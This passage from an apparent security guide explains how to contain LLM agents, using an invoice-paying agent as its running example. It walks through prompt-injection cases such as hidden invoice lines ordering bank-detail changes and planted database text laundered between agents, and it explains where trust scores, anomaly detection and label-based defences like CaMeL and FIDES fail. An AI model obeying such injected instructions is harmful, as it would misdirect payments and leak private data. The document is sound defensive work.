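Zhang and colleagues evaluate AgentWard only on these two cases and report no benchmark totals, so their results don't show how many attacks the layers miss or how much legitimate work they block. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies a similar weakness across the field, where most evaluations use hand-built attack scenarios that make defences hard to compare. AgentWard's prototype also runs as a plugin inside OpenClaw, so an attacker who took over OpenClaw could probably switch off all five layers. The design therefore still needs a sandbox and backend limits around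 it.

### Protection rings from Multics to agents

Protection rings became well known through Multics, an operating system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began developing in the 1960s so that many people could share one computer. The most privileged part of the system ran in ring 0, and users' programs ran in higher-numbered rings. A program in an outer ring could call a more privileged one only through designated entry points called gates. In 1972 Schroeder and Saltzer described hardware that checked these rules each time a program referred to memory.

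Their hardware also prevented one form of the confused deputy problem. If a privileged program used a memory address supplied by a program in an outer ring, the hardware checked the access against the outer ring's rights. A similar rule for the accounts-payable agent would reduce its authority whenever a supplier's email had influenced its next action.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free software package, also uses the rings, but assigns agents to them based on each agent's record. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes four rings and a trust score from 0 to 1,000. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification from May, sets stricter conditions and uses a scale from 0 to 1.

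| Ring | Default score in April 2026 | What the April version permits | Condition in the May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Full system access, including changes to policies | Approval by a human engineer; no score is enough |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordinating other agents and using more powerful tools | Above 0.95, plus consensus |
| 2 | 400 to 699 | Standard tools within the assigned scope | Above 0.60 |
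| 3 | Below 400 | Reading only, inside a sandbox | Default for unknown agents |

The change to ring 0 matters most because, under the April defaults, an agent with a good record could gain the power to rewrite the policies that restrain it. Companies can change the April thresholds, and anyone adopting the toolkit needs to check which values their version uses.

The rings also limit resources. The April version caps execution time, memory, processor use and the rate of requests for each agent. In the May draft, an agent in ring 3 has no network access and can run 2 tools at once and make 5 requests a second. An agent in ring 1 has unrestricted file access and can run 16 tools at once and make 50 requests a second. These rates can stop a runaway loop, but they are very loose for processing invoices. At 5 requests a second, the accounts-payable agent could make all 16,000 of its monthly calls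 in 53 minutes.

Rings bundle permissions, which can conflict with least privilege. The May draft requires ring 1 for any irreversible action other than reading. An agent that makes irreversible payments to suppliers would therefore also get unrestricted file access, which it doesn't need. The company could avoid this by making payments reversible for a few hours, which would lower the requirement to ring 2. The draft also allows temporary promotion, for five minutes by default, but according to the documentation for the relevant package, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the public preview refuses all such requests.

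The toolkit's rings lack the hardware enforcement that the Multics rings had. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, explains that the toolkit enforces its rules in software between the agent and its tools, and that the project recommends separate containers for operating-system isolation. The toolkit's rings belong to the harness perimeter.

### Why a good record does not bound the next loss

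Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* calculates the score T from four components, each between 0 and 1,000:

T = 0.35C + 0.25S + 0.25B + 0.15I

C measures policy compliance, S task success, B the absence of unusual behaviour, and I the state of the agent's identity and credentials. C covers the last 1,000 actions or the last seven days, whichever includes more actions.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent, with a perfect record and a score of 1,000, receives a false invoice for €4,000 that passes all the payment rules. The agent pays it, the toolkit registers no violation, and the task counts as a success, so the score stays at 1,000. An attacker can make the next document unlike anything the agent has handled, so the agent's record offers little evidence about how it will respond. The most the company can lose depends on the agent's permissions and the payment caps, which stay the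 same however well the agent has performed.

The score also falls slowly when the toolkit does detect violations. Each one takes 50 points off C and so 17.5 points off T, which means an agent with a perfect score drops below 900 only after six violations. Because C has a weight of 0.35, policy violations alone can't push the total below 650, which is still enough for ring 2 under the April defaults. In practice the other components would probably fall too, and the guide calls for immediate suspension after an anomaly. But the May draft acknowledges that the standard version of the software records a quarantine without enforcing it.

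Trust decay, which lowers the score of an idle agent, does not address deception either. Microsoft's documents also give different rates for it. Under the calibration guide, an agent loses nothing for its first seven idle days and then 2 points a day. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), another draft specification, deducts 2 points for every hour without a positive signal. An agent with 900 points would fall to 700 in just over four days under the draft, but would still have 900 under the guide. The accounts-payable agent works regularly, so neither rule would lower its score much.

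### The case for trust scores

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* argues that dividing agents into trusted and untrusted doesn't fit systems whose agents keep changing. Fixed permissions go out of date, and a company with hundreds of agents cannot review every agent each week. A falling trust score can show which agents to review first. Under the calibration guide, an agent that drops below 500 keeps only read access until someone reviews it, and one that drops below 300 stops working. Agents cannot change their own scores, can gain no more than 50 points a day, and must wait seven days for promotion.

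The identity draft also looks for sudden changes in behaviour. If p(a) is the share of action a among an agent's actions in the last hour, and q(a) is its share over the previous 30 days, the software calculates:

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

It raises an alert if D exceeds 0.5. Each of the accounts-payable agent's eight calls normally makes up one eighth of its actions. If a manipulated agent began copying the supplier register, so that look-ups there rose to 60% of its calls and the other seven shared the rest equally, D would be about 0.63 and trigger the alert. For the false €4,000 invoice, the agent makes its usual eight calls, so D stays at zero.

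Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests and says policy decisions take less than a tenth of a millisecond. These figures concern whether the code works and how fast it runs, not whether agents with high scores cause less harm. Until there is evidence that they do, a company can use scores to reduce an agent's permissions below a fixed maximum, but shouldn't let a good score raise that maximum.

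### The accounts-payable agent inside its perimeters

With containment around it, the agent's components could be arranged like this:

| Perimeter | Components and settings |
|---|---|
| Instructions and model | The instruction to match invoices with orders, and the model that follows it |
| Harness | Eight approved tools; register look-ups for the current supplier only |
| Sandbox | The harness process, the program that opens invoices, and temporary copies of them; no logins |
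| Network and egress | A supervisor that permits five destinations and adds the logins |
| Backend systems | Payment limits and account numbers taken only from the register; approval for changes to bank details |

Under the May draft, the look-ups would need ring 3, a reversible change to the register would need ring 2, and an irreversible payment would need ring 1. Changing the payment caps is an administrative action, so it belongs in ring 0, out of the agent's reach.

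Suppose an attacker sends an invoice file that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it and runs the attacker's code in the sandbox. The code has bypassed the model and may control the harness. It finds the day's invoices and tries to send them to an outside server, but the supervisor blocks the connection because the server isn't on the list. It finds no logins to steal. It can still send payment requests through the permitted route, but the payment system stops at the daily caps and pays only accounts in the register, which doesn't include the attacker's own.

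The same perimeters do not stop a dishonest supplier that invoices €4,000 for goods it never sent, if an outside carrier has marked them as delivered. The order exists, the bank account is in the register, and the amount needs no approval. The agent makes its normal calls to permitted destinations, and the payment goes out. The daily cap of €10,000 per supplier limits further losses, but to stop the first payment, the company would have had to require its own warehouse to confirm that the goods had arrived.

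## Dividing data, tools and agents into trust zones

The perimeters around the accounts-payable agent limit which systems it can reach and how much it can pay, but they don't control what happens when the model's context contains both a supplier's email and an entry from the supplier register. Trust zones address that problem by controlling what crosses between them.

### Integrity and confidentiality

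Two questions determine where a piece of data belongs. Integrity is how far the company can rely on the content, which depends on who could have written or altered it. Confidentiality is how much harm disclosure would do, and therefore who may read it. The answers vary independently:

| | Disclosure does little harm | Disclosure does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The company's published payment terms | The supplier register |
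| Untrusted | A supplier's public website | An invoice showing a supplier's private prices |

A single "trust level" cannot express both how secret data is and how reliable it is. Suppose the company puts the register at the top of one scale and the supplier's website at the bottom. If data may only move down the scale, nothing on the website can corrupt the register, but the agent is allowed to type register entries into a form on the website. If data may only move up, the entries stay secret, but text from the website can change the register.

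Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of such labels in 1976, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. Each item carries two labels, one for integrity (T for trusted or U for untrusted) and one for confidentiality (L for public or H for secret). Data may move from T to U and from L to H, but not in reverse. The register is (T, H) and the website is (U, L), so data may not move between them in either direction. A single scale would rank one above the other and so allow data to move in one direction.

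When an agent combines two items, the result takes the more restrictive value of each label. Using ⊔ for this combination:

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

A summary that draws on both the register and the website is therefore unreliable and secret.

A more detailed confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. Suppose supplier A and the accounts staff may read A's prices, while supplier B and the accounts staff may read B's. Only the accounts staff are on both lists, so only they may read a comparison of the two. With these labels, the payment tool could refuse a payment to A if the payment reference contained B's bank details.

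### Zones and conduits

The model for controlled crossings comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. A plant operator groups equipment with the same security requirements into zones. The channels between zones, called conduits, have their own requirements. A conduit might let an office computer read production figures from the plant but not send commands to it. The standards treat system integrity and data confidentiality as separate requirements, so a zone can need strong protection for one and little for the other.

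The accounts-payable agent needs four zones:

| Zone | Contents | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier content | Emails, invoices, delivery records written by outside carriers | Untrusted | Secret, with different readers for each supplier |
| Agent workspace | The model's context, temporary files, saved notes | As low as the least trusted item in it | As high as the most secret item in it |
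| Company records | Orders, the supplier register | Trusted | Secret |
| Payment system | The payment tool, limits, payment statuses | Trusted | Secret |

Who wrote the data determines its zone, regardless of where it is stored. Earlier invoices may be stored in the company's own accounting system, but they belong with supplier content because suppliers wrote them. Company records and the payment system have the same labels, but they are separate zones because only the payment system can move money.

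The permitted crossings are the conduits:

| From | To | What crosses | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier content | Agent workspace | Emails, invoices, delivery records | Each item keeps an "untrusted" label |
| Company records | Agent workspace | One order and one register entry | Only for the supplier of the current invoice |
| Agent workspace | Company records | A request to change the register | Staff approve any change to bank details |
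| Agent workspace | Payment system | Supplier number, order number, amount | Match with order and delivery; approval above €5,000; daily caps |
| Company records | Payment system | The supplier's account number | Direct transfer that bypasses the agent |
| Payment system | Agent workspace | Payment status | A code from a fixed list, with no free text |
| Payment system | Supplier | Money and a payment reference | The reference contains only the invoice number |

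Any crossing missing from the table is forbidden. Supplier content, for example, has no direct route into company records or the payment system.

### Why network segmentation is not enough

The company could put the mailbox, the records and the payment system in separate network segments and let a firewall enforce the table's connections, but the agent is allowed to connect to all three. Once it has opened an email and fetched a register entry, both are in the same context, and the model's next output may depend on either. The firewall can check whether the agent may contact the payment system, but not whether the supplier's email prompted the request.

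The firewall also can't determine whether a disclosure to an approved destination is appropriate. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical details, which may be appropriate in a health application but violate privacy when they reach a restaurant-booking service. The paper proposes placing a separate program, called a sidecar, beside each agent to intercept every outgoing request. The sidecar checks the sender, recipient, task and data labels, then allows, redacts or denies the request, or asks the user to approve it. The agents sit in an untrusted zone, and the software that sets the policies sits in a trusted zone where the agents cannot alter it.

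The sidecar still needs an accurate label for whatever the agent sends. The simplest method is to give the entire context the combined label of everything in it. This is safe, but once the accounts-payable agent opened an email, its context would become untrusted and every payment would need approval. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted injections. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, but 37.5% with this kind of labelling and a check before each sensitive call.

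A more useful design has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### The dual-model pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and selects which tools to use, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as variables, so the privileged model can refer to a value by name without receiving its contents.

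For an invoice, the privileged model might use the quarantined model to extract the order number and store it in a variable called order_number. It then calls the order system to look up order_number. An instruction hidden in the invoice never enters the privileged model's context, so it cannot cause that model to request a change to the register.

Separating the privileged model from the quarantined one protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them, because the attacker can still influence what the quarantined model extracts. If the payment tool accepts an account number from a variable, the quarantined model can fill that variable with the attacker's number, and the privileged model will pass it along without reading it.

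### A malicious invoice in CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) adds protection for the values. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter that executes the program attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the company's policies are functions that the interpreter runs whenever the program calls a tool.

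Suppose an attacker sends a copy of a genuine supplier's €4,000 invoice. A line in small type tells the reader to replace the bank details in the register and pay the new account today. CaMeL could handle it like this:

1. The privileged model receives the company's instruction and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a program that extracts the invoice's details, fetches the order, delivery record and register entry, and pays if they agree. Otherwise the program refers the invoice to staff.
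2. The interpreter opens the invoice and stores the text in a variable tagged as supplier content.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and fills in the supplier number, order number, amount and account number. It may obey the hidden line and enter the attacker's account number, but it has no tool for changing the register.
4. The interpreter gives all four values the invoice's tag. The program contains no step that changes the register, and the invoice cannot add one.
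5. The program fetches the company's records and compares them with the extracted values.
6. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the tags. If the account number came from the invoice, it refuses the call. If the number came from the register, the money goes to the genuine supplier.

The amount needs its own rule because it also came from the invoice, and a policy that required a trusted tag on every value would block all payments. The program can avoid this by paying the amount in the order once the invoice matches it, although partial deliveries would then need separate handling.

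*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, illustrates the same behaviour with an email task. The quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays labelled as untrusted wherever the program uses it. A policy can check for that label before the program sends the message.

CaMeL's main guarantee is what security researchers call control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the steps that a plan based on trusted information allows. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. For instance, an attacker could distort the amount extracted from a genuine invoice so that the agent sends the invoice to staff instead of paying it.

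### The cost of planning in advance

The privileged model has to write code to handle tool outputs it hasn't seen, so the company must document the format of every tool's output. The program also can't handle situations its code doesn't cover. If an invoice refers to a second order and the program has no step for fetching that order, the task fails, whereas an ordinary agent would look it up.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of performance with five models on 112 multi-agent tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points, which suggests that better models write better plans.

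*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. The comparison ran CaMeL through an adapter, so a purpose-built installation might do better. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

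### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. Its planning model chooses one call at a time and can react to results, while the surrounding software tracks labels:

1. A wrapper around each tool labels the fields in the tool's reply.
2. If showing a field to the planner would make the context less trusted or more secret, the software stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name. Other fields remain visible.
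3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it gives the whole context the variable's label.
4. Before each call, a policy engine checks the labels. A consequential action requires a trusted context. A tool that sends data out may require that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

The policies can treat each argument separately. For example, the company can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.

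FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. For example, the planner could have the quarantined model check whether an email contains a meeting request, and then create the calendar entry. But if the planner pays any invoice that the quarantined model marks as valid, an attacker needs to change only that one bit to get paid.

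Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed using GPT-4o when no attack was under way:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

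The simple average of the four rows is 84% for the unprotected agent, 50% for FIDES and 42% for an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beat the checked ordinary agent by 16 points. In exchange for the lower average, successful attacks fell from 152 to zero. Without FIDES's policy checks, 21 attacks still succeeded because the planner could open an untrusted variable and continue.

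The zero depends on how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company has no list of future attacks to label from, so it must work out who could write to each field.

The banking failures matter most for the accounts-payable agent. In many of those tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, which blocks the payment. An invoice is also a request for money, so a company using FIDES would need to pass the invoice's contents through fixed fields and compare them with its own records.

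### Newer work on the lost tasks

Research in 2026 has concentrated on recovering the lost tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because they counted a protected agent's task as a failure if it needed a person's approval, but assumed that every action by the unprotected agent had been approved. In tests with the model o3-mini, when a person had to approve every consequential action by the unprotected agent, that agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

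Their own agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES and completed 59.1% of tasks. It gives the planner the labels and policies in advance, so the planner can avoid opening a variable if that would block a later step. With o4-mini, this reduced the average number of approvals across the benchmark from 36.8 to 19.2. The share of tasks completed with approvals allowed fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would save little work in accounts payable, where an invoice normally leads to one payment, so endorsing 2,000 invoices a month would take as many decisions as approving 2,000 payments. An endorsement also covers everything in the document, including any instruction the reader overlooked.

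Changing the policy can help as much as changing the planner. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) kept AgentDojo's built-in GPT-4o agent and changed only the rules around it. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES labelling policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that searches for a permitted way to continue when a step is blocked. The system works with ordinary single-agent loops and creates isolated branches only when a task needs them.

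These designs also differ in running costs. Providers charge for tokens, the units of text that models process. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of the unprotected agent, while the FIDES version added 29.6 times because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

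### False data in a correctly handled field

A dishonest supplier can defeat all of these designs without injecting any instruction. Labels record where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. In the earlier case of the €4,000 invoice for goods never sent, the quarantined model would extract the amount correctly and the interpreter would correctly tag it as untrusted, but the company would still pay.

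An attacker can also corrupt text that the policies allow to be untrusted. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, and no policy blocks it. If the accounts-payable agent wrote a weekly summary of disputed invoices, a supplier could use the same attack to keep its own dispute out.

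Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In one banking test, FIDES had to change a user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so they were hidden from the planner. The planner flagged one transaction as suspicious based only on its size and changed the password. The context stayed trusted throughout and the benchmark counted this as a success, even though the planner had never read the descriptions.

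Labels can leak a little information as well. FIDES tracks the data that passes into a call but not what an observer could infer from the order of the calls. If the agent contacted the payment system only when a supplier's credit record was good, anyone who saw that call could infer that the record was good.

### Use in production

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES, which began as research, was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Microsoft's documentation says FIDES comes in the framework's core package and checks policies before a sensitive tool runs. The announcement says most agents in production still rely on defensive instructions to the model or a hand-written list of permitted items.

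A design's availability is weak evidence that companies use it, because a developer must still label the company's data and write policies for its tools. The evidence for CaMeL comes from research code running on benchmarks. A company that adopts either design for payments today should therefore test it on its own invoices and keep the limits in the payment system.

A company can get some of the benefit without either product. The accounts-payable agent's task is so regular that a developer could write the program once, instead of having a model write it for each invoice. A quarantined model would extract the fields, fixed code would compare them, and an agent would plan only when handling exceptions. This is less flexible, but it makes the zones much easier to enforce.

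### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose the company splits the work among three agents: one reads invoices, another submits payments, and a coordinator assigns tasks to both. The group could be insecure even if each agent used CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. CaMeL kept this instruction away from the privileged models of the database agent and the coordinator. The coordinator then pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the planted text and added the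 email to its program.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can include a tool's output in their instructions to each other, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee control-flow integrity for a group that uses any tool with untrusted output.

One solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two parts. One part contains the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other contains variables, which keep their tags. The receiving agent's privileged model cannot read these variables. The invoice coordinator would send the instruction "pay the supplier in the variable supplier_number" and pass the number separately.

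The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, running 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the new protocol lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average. The attacks were fixed in advance, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test gives little indication of how strong models would fare against attackers who adapt.

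Multi-CaMeL also inherits a gap that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program starts with the value "bank changed: no" and switches it to "yes" only if the supplier's email mentions a new bank. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter may leave "no" marked as trusted, even though the supplier determined that value by leaving that out. The protocol's proof assumes an interpreter that catches such cases.

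Uncompromised agents can also pass each other the wrong data. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a subordinate agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinator's program, written in advance, continued without detecting the substitution. An invoice program should therefore check that a delivery record has the right order number and date before using it.

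An agent that receives a task also needs its own permissions for it, because a trusted instruction does not by itself entitle the agent to use the coordinator's credentials.

### Shared memory

Shared memory can also make untrusted data look trusted later. If the invoice-reading agent saved a note there about a supplier's new bank, the payment agent would find what looked like an internal record, because one of the company's own agents wrote it, although its content came from an email.

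Costa and colleagues' model prevents this by carrying labels into storage. When a tool writes to memory, the new entry takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and anything the tool may have read:

ℓ(note) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(data read)

The note about the bank therefore stays untrusted however many agents copy or summarise it. If the payment agent retrieves the note, the software can hide it in a variable or mark the agent's context as untrusted. The details should enter the register as a trusted record only after a deliberate step, such as a member of staff confirming the change with the supplier.

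Confidentiality labels also matter for agent memory, because an agent working on supplier A's invoice should not retrieve notes about supplier B's prices. OpenAI advises companies to isolate and review persistent context and to test that it cannot silently redirect sensitive actions. Keeping a separate memory for each supplier helps isolate this context, but the agents can then no longer compare suppliers.

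Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each receives its instructions from a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, message queues and agents that communicate as equals for future work. A company that uses any of these can still keep labels attached to data, as Multi-CaMeL does, but it would have no proof that the whole system is secure.

### Tools that change zone after an update

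A tool's zone depends on who can write what it returns, who can see what it receives, and what it can change. An update can alter any of these. Suppose the order look-up returns only numbers entered by the company's purchasing staff, and a new version adds a comment field that suppliers can fill in. The tool keeps the same name and address, but part of its output now belongs in the zone for supplier content.

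Label inheritance can hide this change. In FIDES, a record's label applies to every field that doesn't have its own. If the company has labelled the whole order record as trusted, the new comment field also becomes trusted, and an instruction in it would appear directly in the planner's context. Labelling fields individually, with "untrusted" and "secret" as the defaults, avoids this.

The threat models for CaMeL and FIDES assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so an attacker who can edit a tool's description can put text straight into the privileged model's context. The company needs to control tool changes separately.

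A tool registry is a list of approved tools that the harness consults before offering one to the agent. For the accounts-payable agent, each entry could record:

- the tool's owner, version and exact description;
- the fields it returns, with the possible authors of each;
- the data it receives, with everyone who can read that data;
- its zone, and the crossings in which it may take part.

When a tool's version, description or list of fields changes, the harness should stop offering the tool until its owner has classified it again. A tool hosted by another company may change its behaviour without changing its version number. The harness can compare each reply with the approved list of fields and block any that don't fit, but it won't detect a change in who writes to an existing field. For example, if an outside carrier takes over the delivery records from the warehouse, the field still contains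 a date and a quantity. The tool's supplier has to disclose that change, or the company using the tool has to find it in a regular review.

Reclassification must also cover data the company has already stored. If the comment field was open to suppliers for three weeks before anyone noticed, notes and summaries made from it during those weeks still have trusted labels. The company can find them if the agents' memory includes the source and tool version of each entry. Otherwise, it would have to treat everything the agents saved in those three weeks as untrusted.

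## Issuing and withdrawing an agent's authority

Trust zones control which data may cross into the payment system. The payment system also has to establish which agent is making a request, on whose behalf, and for which task.

### An identity of its own

Giving the accounts-payable agent a clerk's username and password would be the quickest way to connect it, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes this as a common pattern and warns against it. The agent would gain all of the clerk's permissions, including many it doesn't need to process invoices. The payment log would name the clerk for payments she never saw, and the company couldn't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers too. Sharing a login also undermines non-repudiation, which is the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they can't later deny it.

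An account shared with other software causes similar problems. If the agent and a nightly reporting program use the same login, the reporting program can also pay suppliers, and investigators can't tell which one made a payment.

OpenAI therefore recommends giving agents identities separate from those of employees. It treats an agent's identity as a combination of a list of the software the agent is built from, identifiers for the running program and the task, and often identifiers for the session and the connecting software. The record should also name the clerk as the person the agent is working for.

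A valid credential still doesn't show that an action belongs to the task. In the earlier €900 subscription renewal example, the agent would use its own login, and the payment system would correctly recognise it. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls don't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions, and recommends limiting permissions to each task.

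### From sign-in to expiry

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose doing this with existing standards. The main one is OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program receives a token, a digital record that it presents as proof of permission. OpenAI, which employs one of the paper's co-authors, describes a similar arrangement. For one €4,000 invoice, the steps could be:

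1. A clerk signs in through the company's usual login page and starts the task.
2. The company's task service creates a task token, which names the clerk and the purpose: to settle one invoice against one order.
3. The runtime, meaning the running copy of the agent's software, proves its identity. A provisioning service checks where it is running and whether its software is the approved version, then issues a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The task service ties the task token to the same runtime.
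4. The harness presents the task token to an authorisation server, which compares the requested access with the task and the company's policy. If they agree, the server exchanges the task token for a credential that covers one action at one system.
5. The harness sends the credential with the payment request. The payment system checks it and applies its own limits.
6. The payment credential expires after five minutes. The task token expires when the agent finishes the invoice.

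The harness repeats the exchange for each system the agent needs. If every tool call had its own credential, the server would issue 16,000 a month, or about one every three minutes, which is a light load for software.

Some invoices may arrive overnight, when no clerk is there to start a task. The agent can then use OAuth to obtain a token on its own behalf. That token doesn't identify a user, so the company needs to record which system started the task and who is responsible for the agent.

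The payment credential could carry the fields below. Most of the names come from OAuth and related standards, while "task_id" is the company's own addition.

| Field | Value for this invoice | What the payment system can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | The accounts-payable agent | Requests from agents with no right to pay |
| sub | The clerk who started the task | Requests for someone who has lost that authority |
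| aud | The payment system | Credentials issued for a different system |
| scope | Submit a payment | Other operations, such as adding a payee |
| authorization_details | Supplier 208, order 5513, €4,000 | A different supplier, order or amount |
| task_id | Task 71904 | Requests from a task that has ended |
| jti | A unique number | A second use of the same credential |
| exp | 10:05, five minutes after issue | Late requests |
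| cnf | A fingerprint of the runtime's public key | Requests signed with any other key |

The last field protects against theft. Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, but a thief who obtains a key-bound token also needs the runtime's private key. The credential omits the account number because the payment system takes it from the supplier register.

The credential is only as reliable as the process that fills in its details. If the authorisation server accepts whatever supplier and amount the agent requests, a manipulated agent can obtain a valid credential for a fraudulent payment. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a plain-language task into specific permissions, but the method is outside the scope of their draft.

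For invoices, the company can solve this with fixed code that takes the supplier and amount from the purchase order. The €900 renewal would then fail at the exchange, because no order exists. An agent with an open-ended task, such as investigating why a supplier's deliveries are late, has no comparable record, so its credentials would have to be broader and the limits at each backend system would matter more.

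### Passing authority to a sub-agent

When one agent gives part of its work to another, the sub-agent may receive less authority than its parent but never more. If A is the set of actions an agent may take and E is the time its authority expires, the rule is:

A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(parent) and E(sub-agent) ≤ E(parent)

Suppose the company again splits its agent into a coordinator, an invoice reader and a payment agent. The coordinator's task token covers reading one invoice, looking up one order and making one payment of up to €4,000. The coordinator can give the reader access to only that invoice and the payment agent permission to submit only that payment. The authorisation server has to enforce these limits, because a manipulated coordinator could request broader access.

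The subset rule limits each sub-agent's authority but not their combined authority. A coordinator authorized to pay €4,000 could authorize two sub-agents to pay €4,000 each without breaking the rule, and together they could pay €8,000. To prevent this, the payment system can add up all payments made under the same task number and refuse any that would bring the total above €4,000.

Sub-agents also need their own identities. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which sub-agents use their coordinator's credentials. To the payment system, every request then appears to come from the coordinator. Other participants asked how agents could share a credential tied to a key, and suggested that existing OAuth measures could prevent the sharing. Those measures help only if the developer uses them.

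A similar problem arises inside tools. A payment tool may consist of several small services that pass a request along. If they also pass along the agent's access token, someone who finds the token in a log could use it to start a new, larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token when the request enters the tool. The transaction token covers a single transaction and becomes useless if anyone changes the amount.

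Delegation between companies is less settled. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens suit one organisation and a few handovers, but do not adequately limit authority that agents pass on repeatedly between companies. If the accounts-payable agent dealt with a supplier's agent, the company would do better to treat the supplier's agent as an outsider than to delegate any authority to it.

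### Standards still in progress

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is not yet a standard. They published its third revision in July 2026 as individuals. According to its status page, the IETF's working group on workload identity (a workload is any running program) has since adopted the proposal, and a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which it may still change substantially.

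The authors' central claim is that agents are workloads, so the identity systems companies already use for software can serve them too. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from within the author group, attributes the confusion to an "assembly gap" rather than to missing standards. The authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they work for companies that sell identity products, including Okta, Ping Identity and Amazon's cloud business. The approach is also practical, because a company can start with software it already owns.

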